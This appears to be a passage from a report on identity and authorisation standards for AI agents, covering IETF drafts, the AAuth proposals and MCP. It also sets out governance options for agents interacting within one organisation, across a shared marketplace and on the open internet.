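*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists AIMS as the work of an IETF working group, which gives it more standing than it had as its authors' own proposal. It is still a draft that the group can change or abandon. The February text was also meant to be informational, so even after publication it would be guidance rather than a standard.

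Many other drafts never get that far. A draft expires after about six months unless somebody renews it. The February version of Ni and Liu's *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), which also proposed identities for agents, was due to expire on 1 September.

In March, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned NIST that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. The foundation's work now draws on a proposal by Dick Hardt called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have proposed a different AAuth, which would extend OAuth. A product that advertises support for AAuth could support either one, and neither is a finished standard. Flanagan wrote a field guide partly to sort out the confusion.

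Some specifications that developers already use also depend on drafts. MCP requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft, and MCP's preferred way of identifying clients is a draft too. Developers may have to adapt when the final text appears, but relying on these drafts isn't necessarily unsafe, since OAuth 2.1 largely consolidates established practice.

Much like the AIMS contributors, *Delegation Without Trust* found that the individual technologies were mature but that no standard combined them for handovers between agents. A company can combine them for its own agents, as Dantuluri and Sundi did with their broker, but without a common standard, another company's agents may not be able to use the resulting system.

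### When the other agent belongs to somebody else

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

An organisation that governs every agent can carry out the whole admission check itself, because it knows where the agents came from, can test them together and can switch any of them off. It can also use safeguards from human organisations, such as never letting the same agent both request and approve a payment. Safeguards that rely on the threat of dismissal do not work on agents, so the report recommends that a responsible party answer for each agent's actions.

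Where several organisations work under shared rules, as in an online marketplace, each controls only what its own agents may do. A buyer's company usually cannot inspect a seller's agent or repeat its evaluation, and the seller may have an incentive to describe it too favourably. The marketplace operator can require identities, keep a common register and exclude members who break the rules. No single company can reconstruct the whole chain from its own logs, so the shared rules should also specify who keeps the records and how quickly members must pass on a revocation.

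On the open internet, nobody governs all the agents. The report recommends that each organisation start from distrust and contain and verify every interaction. Groups of organisations can build shared registries and standards, but participation is voluntary. Nobody is currently in a position to act on some of the risks, and the report identifies these for policymakers without recommending particular laws.

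In mid-2026, the Gradient Institute consulted people from marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and AI start-ups. It found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that start their own workers. Their customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs, and when one handed a customer's request to another, it usually passed on the full original context, which reduces the risk of losing a restriction. But workplace agents with different users could already affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code without being directly connected.

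Customers' own agents are harder to control. People can use OpenClaw without anyone else's approval, and such agents are starting to use companies' websites. If a customer has given the agent a password, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials for agents linked to a user's identity, but that this work is at an early stage.

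Until such credentials exist, a company can avoid giving outside agents any authority. It can treat their messages as untrusted data, let its own agents answer routine questions, and ask the customer to confirm payments or account changes through a separate channel that the outside agent cannot use. A company that chooses to operate in an open environment can limit the risks by offering outside agents a few fixed operations instead of a general-purpose agent of its own.
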